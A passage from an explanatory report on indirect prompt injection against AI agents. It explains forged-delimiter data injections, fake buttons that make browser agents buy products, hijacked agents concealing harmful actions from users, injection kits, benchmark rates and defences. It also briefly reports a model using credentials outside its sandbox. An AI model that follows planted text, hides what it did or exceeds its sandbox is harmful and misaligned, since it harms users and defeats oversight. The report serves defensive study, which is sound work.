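- Agent data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model responds roughly as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions. In the second, it responds as if trusted software had supplied the text, and the agent continues with the user's own task using false information.

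An attacker can forge a message by imitating *delimiters*, the punctuation that separates one item from the next. An inbox assistant may receive each email as a record with quotation marks and brackets around the sender, subject and body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague named as the sender. The mail software treats this as one email from the attacker, but the model may read it as two.

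SQL injection also abuses delimiters, but it requires exact punctuation, which a program can neutralise by marking it as ordinary text. Inexact punctuation can still fool a language model. In tests on structured records with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), forgeries that used the neutralised form of the quotation mark worked 41.8% of the time, and those that used dollar signs instead worked 38.8% of the time. A strict parser would have rejected both. Whether the forgery looked like a complete record mattered more than its punctuation. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31–43% of the time and incomplete ones 12–20%.

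The researchers demonstrated the attack on products in use. In the browser case, a user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews. The agent's software numbers the elements on the page in order, so an attacker can predict which number the "Buy Now" button will get. The attacker posts a review containing a fake "Read More" button with that number. When the model chooses "Read More" to see more reviews, the software looks up the number and clicks "Buy Now", which buys the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers.

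In one case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error by applying the solution that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub. Limiting the request to the maintainer's solution is a sensible precaution, since anyone can comment there. The attacker posts a comment that contains a second, forged comment under a maintainer's name, with a command to run. In another case, the attacker proposes a change to a project's code and adds a fake record to the description, showing that the agent has already fetched the code and received harmless code. The agent reviews that harmless code, then merges the attacker's malicious change. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI if the developer approved the step.

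Such text contains little that a filter for injected instructions could detect. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available scanner, flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections in the researchers' tests and none of the 108 data injections. Against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defences, 0.2% of the ordinary injections and 49.1% of the data injections succeeded. This contrast probably exaggerates how well models resist injected instructions, because the 935 ordinary injections were a static set from an existing public benchmark, while the data injections were new.

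An attacker also needs to know how the target agent formats its data. This is easy to find out if the software runs on the attacker's own computer, and harder if the format exists only on a company's servers. Choi told The Hacker News that the team had extracted server-side formats from GPT, Claude and Gemini models by jailbreaking them, with varying effort. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack is valid. As of July, the team had not heard of any fix, and there were no public reports of criminals using the attack.

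### Why the user may not notice

A hijacked agent can take a harmful action and then give the user a final response with no clue that anything went wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *concealment* in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

In a public competition, 464 participants attacked agents running 13 models, and part of their goal was to conceal the attack from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a summary of the remaining mail and misses the deadline. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second model judged whether the final response hid it. Participants found successful attacks against all 13 models.

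An attacker can conceal an attack because the model writes its final report from the same context that contains it. An attacker who can get the model to act can often also get it to leave something out. The EchoLeak email, for example, contained an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source. In agent data injection, the attacker doesn't need such an instruction, because the model reports that it applied the maintainer's fix, as its context indicates.

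Many products let users inspect a log of the agent's tool calls, which the harness usually records independently of what the model writes. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs rarely help because they are too long and complex for people to check. The model's written reasoning is also too long and complex to check, and leading developers typically don't show it in full.

Approval requests come before the damage, but they can have the same problem. In the browser attack, Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation to click an element without saying which one. The coding agents showed more detail, including their reasoning, which wrongly attributed the forged comment to a maintainer. A developer could catch this by reading the thread on GitHub, but would then be doing part of the agent's job.

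### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train the model to resist malicious instructions in the text it reads. OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the system's instructions highest, followed by the developer's, the user's, and any in a tool's output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents training exercises that pair a simple rule from a higher-ranked source, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", with a lower-ranked message written to make the model break it. The model is rewarded if its reply follows the rule. A short program checks the reply, because a model acting as judge could make mistakes. The paper also avoids exercises that a model could pass by refusing everything.

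OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that after this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini correctly resolved 95% of conflicts between system and user instructions in an internal test, up from 84%. It also did better on two prompt injection benchmarks, but its win rate in chat against an older model fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

Ranking instructions by source only helps if the model correctly identifies who wrote each one. If it mistakes a stranger's sentence for the user's, it gives that sentence the user's rank and finds no conflict. Ranking also doesn't stop forged facts, because they contain no instruction to rank.

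It is unclear how much training improves a model's ability to identify roles. Ye and colleagues believe that current models mostly memorise what known attacks look like, so developers will have to keep responding to new ones. OpenAI reports that its gains carried over to attacks absent from training, which suggests that the model did more than memorise examples. But those tests measured behaviour, and a model can behave better without perceiving roles more accurately. Running Ye's probes on a model before and after hierarchy training would help show whether its perception of roles had improved.

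### Scanning what comes in

A scanner is a separate classifier that examines emails, pages and tool results before they reach the agent's model, and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Some scanners search for known attack phrases, while others are models trained on examples of attacks. David C is wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers handle rewording better, but Ravia says there are few good collections of real attacks to train them on.

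Even a better classifier would lack information it needs to recognize some attacks. "Send the updated employee list to the auditors" is a legitimate request in one company's inbox and an attack in another's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One email, reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI writes that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the classifier often lacks the necessary context.

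### Checking what goes out

A check on actions runs after the model chooses an action and before the harness carries it out. It has an advantage over scanning because it only needs to detect the action an attack leads to, not the attack itself.

Some defences use a second model to compare each proposed action with the user's request. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to browsers with agents and announces several defences for Chrome. One is a separate Gemini-based model that checks whether each action serves the user's goal. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that this model is isolated from untrusted web content, so hostile text on a page can't reach it directly.

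A harmful action that fits the task will pass this kind of check. Choi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a checker that reads the agent's whole context, and it allowed 94 of their 108 data injections. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but gave the right reason for only one. Chrome's design differs, so these figures don't apply to it. Isolation also creates a difficulty, because a checker that can't read the page needs another trustworthy source to determine that "Read More" is really "Buy Now".

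Other checks monitor what data the agent sends out. OpenAI's Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent. This type of check targets the outgoing request that EchoLeak depended on, regardless of how persuasive the email is. It does not prevent harm that involves sending nothing out, such as deleting a file or marking an email as read.

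The strictest version labels every piece of data with its origin and applies fixed rules about where it may go. In tests by Choi and colleagues, one such system, CaMeL in its strict mode, stopped all 108 data injections. But the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. A system around the model can therefore enforce exact separation, but few users today would accept such a large drop in completed tasks. Narrower rules about what an agent may do interfere less with its tasks, and they are part of designing its permissions.

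### Do several layers add up?

The usual reply to these gaps is that an attacker has to get through every layer of defense. Google aims to make attacks on Chrome "difficult and costly", in the words of SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand would get through all three.

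However, these defences often miss the same attacks. Agent data injection can get past hierarchy training, input scanning and a check against the user's goal, all because it contains no instruction and leaves the task unchanged. It succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent whose model already had hierarchy-style training. The rate was 50.0% with the input scanner added, and 45.4% with the goal check, AlignmentCheck, added instead. Fairly independent defences can fail too. EchoLeak faced several, and the researchers got through by working on one at a time.

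Layers of defence add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. Atlas's random identifiers blocked the false "Read More" button even though nothing checked whether the review was honest. In the researchers' tests, adding random tags to the names of data fields cut the success rate of data injection from 49.1% to 28.7%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement that the agent then totalled, so they did not need to forge a particular field.

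Several layers of defense also provide more chances to notice an attack in progress. David C expects attackers will usually need to refine an injection against a live system, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may be the first sign of an attack.

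## How often do hijacking attacks succeed in tests?

In tests published during 2026, the share of attempts that hijacked an agent ranged from under 0.1% to 17.8%. In an older study, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences tested. The rate varies greatly between models, and it also depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and what the tester counts as a success.

### A competition with prizes

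The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026 is the best public record of what determined attackers can do to agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools, for instance in shopping, finance or healthcare. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

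In each scenario, the attacker wrote text for one fixed place that a real attacker might control, such as an advertisement on a web page or a comment in a file. The text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action that resembled its ordinary work. For example, it had to make a coding agent add a backdoor to a program while fixing a bug.

In one test, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of them (roughly 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and agents writing code (2.5%).

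In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final response. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful action, which may matter more to users. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of its harmful actions, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

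Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing, and they knew the exact tool call they had to produce. A real attacker would have to find out or guess these details. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters normally used with their models.

The attackers did have these advantages, but the average success rate is not a worst case, because it counts every failed experiment, including those of beginners. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (the count excludes four scenarios from an opening round). When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% average for Opus 4.5 therefore reflects how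 hard it was to find an attack more than how reliably one worked afterwards.

Some attacks also worked on other models. The 44 benchmark attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the whole exchange as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attack developed against a strong model may therefore work on weaker ones with little extra effort.

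A model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models resisted attacks best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, which makes a bias towards Anthropic less likely.

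### Benchmark scores in late 2026

Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and collects attacks from them into a benchmark. It replays these attacks on newer models without revising them for each model. Developers publish the results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany a model's release. The usual score is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works, averaged over the scenarios.

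Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September the benchmark had grown to the 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, covers 1,810 attacks from competitions in the same period.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July version | Success within 15 attempts, September version |
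|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison. Most of the rest scored between 24% and 53%. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked slightly ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

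The table does not include the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model behind Fable 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. No attacker was involved, so this figure isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

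Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model hadn't changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from later competitions. If the original 28 scenarios still gave 2.0%, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to produce the September score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose, from 20.0% to 27.0%, which suggests that the new material was harder for models in general, not just for Claude. The September runs on Opus 5 also included Anthropic's ordinary filters for dangerous requests, a small change in the testing conditions.

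Models that were targets in a competition tend to do worse on the attacks it produced, because participants tailored those attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets. This is fairer than mixing the two groups, but every model in the comparison then faces attacks written for some other model.

Newer models resist the same attacks much better than their predecessors. Fable 5.1's attack success rate is less than a sixth of Fable 5's, and Astra's is under a third of Sol's. However, Fable 5.1's rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a screen, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tools.

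Developers' own tests can rank models differently from outside benchmarks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal test results for indirect injection on the three GPT-5.6 models. Luna did best at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Gray Swan's July benchmark reversed the order, with Sol at 20.0%, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%.

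OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and also trains them against attacks of this kind. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in this test, up from 96.23% for Sol. A model trained against one attacker may do less well against others, so Astra's 8.5% result on the outside benchmark is more useful.

Some developers have published very little about how their models do on these tests. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found no injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had reported a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks that it has since dropped because recent models nearly always passed.

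### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic reports that hijacking attacks on Fable 5 succeed 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 6.5% of the time with 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate for 15 would be 1 − 0.994^15, or 8.6%.

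Rounding explains a little of this gap. A published 0.6% could be anything from 0.55% to 0.65%, for which the formula gives 7.9% to 9.3%, still too high. The gap exists mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in them. Repeat successes in the same scenario don't increase the number of scenarios with at least one success.

The numbers Anthropic reports for Fable 5 would result if attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in one-eighth of the scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate would then be 0.6% for a single attempt, 4.9% within ten attempts and 6.5% within 15. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but this much clustering of successes in a few scenarios is enough to explain the figures.

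For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the difference between the predicted and reported success rates. Using the published rate of 0.1% per attempt, the formula predicts a 1.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 1.0%. The more precise rate is 0.07% (five successes in 7,124 runs), which gives a prediction of 1.0%.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some targets resist every attack tried.

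An average success rate can also understate the risk to anyone whose agent does the vulnerable task. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which it operated a screen. With extended thinking (written reasoning before each answer), 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the attempts were spread evenly across scenarios, about 7.6% of those in that scenario succeeded.

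### One message, many inboxes

An attacker can send the same email to many people as well as repeat it over time. At Fable 5's success rate of 0.6% per attempt, an email to 1,000 inboxes managed by the model would hijack six agents on average. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, it would hijack less than one on average, and an email to 100,000 inboxes would hijack about 70. These figures are rough because an inbox assistant is closest to the benchmark's tool scenarios, in which no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

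The results would also be more uneven than the average suggests, because a thousand copies of one email all carry the same attack. Most emails would fail everywhere, while an occasional one would work in a large share of inboxes. Anthropic puts this more strongly, warning that one successful email could compromise every agent that summarises it.

An attacker can also open an account with the same assistant and test messages on her own inbox until she finds one that works, then send it out. The benchmark's rate for a random attack would greatly underestimate how often such an email succeeds. Gray Swan's competition is a better guide because it replayed successful attacks, and at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked a second time. But the replays repeated the same scenario exactly, whereas real inboxes differ, and a real email would also have to get past any filters the provider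 has added.

### When the attacker can adapt

Testing with old attacks has misled people before. In CAISI's January 2025 test, newly developed attacks raised the success rate against the same model from 11% to 81%.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did something similar to published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Then they revised their attacks against each defence, using several methods:

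- gradient descent, which calculates from the model's internals which changes to the text would help
- reinforcement learning, which rewards another model for writing better attacks
- random search, which keeps the variations that get closest to the goal
- people working by hand

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The original tests used attacks written before each defence existed, and a real attacker has no reason to use only those.

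Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show the same kind of gap within a single document. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on its coding agents had a 0.3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. In an adaptive coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of 40 scenarios had at least one successful attack. A scanner that inspects tool outputs cut the success rate by more than three-quarters, to 2.05%, but cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack by less than half, to 18.

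The adaptive test uses Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Anthropic says that in the July version, Shade first practises on the 40 test scenarios against older models, then attacks the new model 200 times in each scenario. The fixed benchmark has no practice stage or long run of attempts, and it uses attacks that people developed against other models.

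This doesn't fully explain the result, because Shade succeeded much less often in July. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 with extended thinking and 0.45% on Claude Mythos 5. The successes on Opus 5 came in 13 of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 is newer than both models, and Anthropic found it at least as resistant as Fable 5 in every setting.

A likely reason is that many of the attacks reached the older Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answers when Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber requests block a request to Fable 5.1, and the September tests included this fallback. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback occurred in about half of the coding runs. In July, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. If half of the September attempts reached Opus 4.8 and the rest succeeded about 0.5% of the time, the average would be between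 4% and 9%. A stronger version of Shade could account for the remainder.

If that is right, a filter meant to stop people from misusing the model also makes some users' agents easier to hijack. The fixed benchmark did not show this effect. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself, which is practically the same rate.

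Adaptive tests can overstate how often attacks succeed. Anthropic calls the conditions deliberately permissive, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up in advance and risks detection with each failed attempt. This objection applies more to a company's private agent than to a popular product that anyone can install and practise attacking.

Adaptive tests also show progress. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 of 14 (57.1%) with them. Five months later, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios. The attackers in the two tests may not have been equally strong, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

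### Is browser hijacking nearly solved?

The strongest claim of a successful defense concerns agents that browse the web, which routinely read text written by strangers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's July tests, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the company's safeguards on. VentureBeat put the attack success rate for a browser agent running the previous model, Opus 4.8, at about 31% before safeguards.

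This result is stronger evidence than zero successes against a fixed list of attacks, because Anthropic let the attackers in the browser test revise their attempts. But Anthropic was testing its own product on scenarios it chose. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, many attacks could succeed across millions of web pages.

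Anthropic's February tests also produced a zero: all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even with no safeguards in place, according to VentureBeat. By July, Shade attacks succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, even with extended thinking. The models and probably the tests were different, so the later result doesn't prove the earlier one wrong. But it does show that a zero for one model is weak evidence about the next test or the next model.

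Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model to follow a planted instruction, which leaves out attacks that don't use one. For example, the fake "Read More" button that Choi and colleagues used against Claude in Chrome contains no instruction, so an agent could have an attack success rate of zero by Anthropic's measure and still click the button and buy the product.

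## Are agents being hijacked in real attacks?

Attackers are trying to hijack agents outside the laboratory, but as of early December 2026 very few public cases show a hijacked agent harming its user. Reports of attacks "in the wild" mostly describe traps, such as web pages with hidden instructions, which show only that somebody made an attempt. When researchers demonstrate a flaw in a product, they show that an attempt could have worked. Only a victim with a traceable loss is evidence that an attack succeeded.

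### Traps on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for traps in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for well-known phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then sorted the matches by intent, and people reviewed the results.

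Many of the real injections were pranks, such as a hidden request to "tweet like a bird". Others were meant to promote a business, add context to AI summaries, or keep agents away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered these attacks crude and found little use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

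Prompt injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count, so the rise could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. Some of the pages looked like experiments by individual site owners.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. The sites' own operators had written four-fifths of these injections. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387, and the most common text was an instruction for AI systems to return random numbers. The researchers class this as offensive, although a site owner who feeds junk to a scraper may just be protecting content. Only 13 injections were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted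 just the model's system prompt.

The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages that contained them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injections most often, at a rate of 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

Prompt injections can be intrusive even when used defensively. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese cloud provider had sent agents prompts seeking sensitive local data to combat abuse. The company says it will stop.

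### Ten payloads and a fake advertisement

The security company Forcepoint published a smaller but more alarming collection in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites with instructions for agents. One payload told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another directed them to a donation link. One asked for a secret API key (a password that programs use), one was meant to delete files, and one was meant to send agents to a site's administration page. Two were meant to make the model refuse to answer, two promoted a site or its author, and the last looked like a test of which systems would respond.

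Sewani seems to go too far in treating all ten as attacks. The page that asks for an API key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden string players look for in hacking contests, so the page may be part of a puzzle. One of the refusal payloads asks for a poem about corn instead. The PayPal instruction looks more like a real attack, but Sewani reports no victims of any of the ten.

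Several sites used the same wording, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tooling, but copying would explain it equally well. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their collection, most of which had nothing to do with crime. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

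*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page with a much clearer criminal motive. The page, found in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and the scammers had hidden instructions in it for AI ad checkers to approve the ad. They made 24 separate attempts on the one page, using invisible text, encoded text and several languages, and labelled many of them by method in the page's code. Unit 42 writes that such attacks are "being actively weaponized", but that it knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled an ad checker in use.

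### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it excludes most social media. It also contains no email, calendar invitations, private documents or company chats. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who wants one company's data has more reason to write to its staff than to publish a web page and wait. Searches for known phrases also miss reworded instructions and attacks that use only false data.

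Email attacks can work under favourable conditions. In August 2026, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reported a laboratory test at Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email took over a summariser. The summariser had no protective layers, so the test doesn't show how well commercial assistants would resist the attack. It also didn't measure how many such emails criminals send.

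### Injection tools for sale

Some criminals are preparing to use these channels. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security company Proofpoint in the summer of 2026, describes injection tools on sale in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The company found tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages as bait.

The email tool adds white text on a white background, which a person can't see but a mail agent will read. The PDF tool creates what looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement, with a hidden instruction to send all spreadsheets to the attacker. When Proofpoint's researchers checked this file with VirusTotal, a service that runs many malware scanners at once, none of the scanners flagged it. The file contains no malicious code, so a conventional scanner has little to find.

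The calendar tool may be the most worrying. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before anyone accepts it, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings will read the agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the agenda contained an instruction for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. Unlike older scams with calendar invitations, this attack doesn't need the victim to click a link.

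An advertisement for a tool is weak evidence that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDFs because of its position in the file. It had not yet seen criminals use such hidden text regularly or at scale.

### Flaws that researchers found first

Demonstrations of agent hijacking are far more common than real attacks. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in AI tools, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. In July 2026, four research teams each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

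TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that security researchers at Salt Labs used an email to make Manus, a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's Gmail, run their code. Their first email contained a hidden instruction, which Manus recognised and reported to the user. They then disguised a small program in a rarely used encoding that writes JavaScript with only a handful of different characters. Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode the message, and warned the user afterwards. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

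The program was harmless, but the test showed that a stranger's email could run code inside a product people were using. Like the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the test is good evidence of what a criminal could have done before the fix, but it can't establish whether one did.

### Live attacks on agents

The clearest public case of a live attack on an agent is from October 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name and follow them as project instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which let an attacker use accounts the victim is already logged in to.

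Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but couldn't determine how the file had reached the folder. It guesses that a compromised website made the browser download it. This is one company's account of an attack that real criminals attempted and defenders caught, so it falls just short of confirmed harm.

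Larger incidents involving agents had other causes. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises OWASP's review of incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026, which singled out three as especially serious. Two involved agents that overstepped during tests, and the third was a series of worms that spread through compromised software packages. None of the three began with an outsider using a message to hijack someone's assistant.

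### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The theft is the biggest recent incident involving an AI tool, though the tool belonged to Binance.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes the exchange's preliminary report of 3 November. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer. After an interview he downloaded a coding assignment,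 which infected his work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of these engineers had permission to deploy containers, the packages in which companies run software on their servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own container, which ran a script that launched the theft. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* adds that the attackers gained access to the internal service that signs transactions, and that 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes.

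Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers took over the AI tool. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes a statement that lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques but gives no details of what the tool did or what access it had. The attackers may have hijacked it with planted text, which would make this by far the most costly known case of prompt injection. They may also have used the infected computer to log in as the employee and given the tool ordinary requests, or exploited a conventional flaw in its software. Binance says it has rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, which is consistent with all three explanations.

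Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. He points out that the other steps needed no language model: a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy software. This seems right based on the public record. The attackers may have used AI to write the recruiter's messages or the malware, but the techniques all predate it. It is unknown whether they could have reached the other two engineers without the tool, so it is not yet clear how much the tool added to the loss.

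### Why are there so few confirmed victims?

A public case of harm needs several things to happen in a row. Somebody has to attack an agent, the attack has to succeed, the hijacked agent has to be able to do damage, someone has to notice and trace the damage to the agent, and the case has to become public. As a formula:

public cases = A × s × d × n × p

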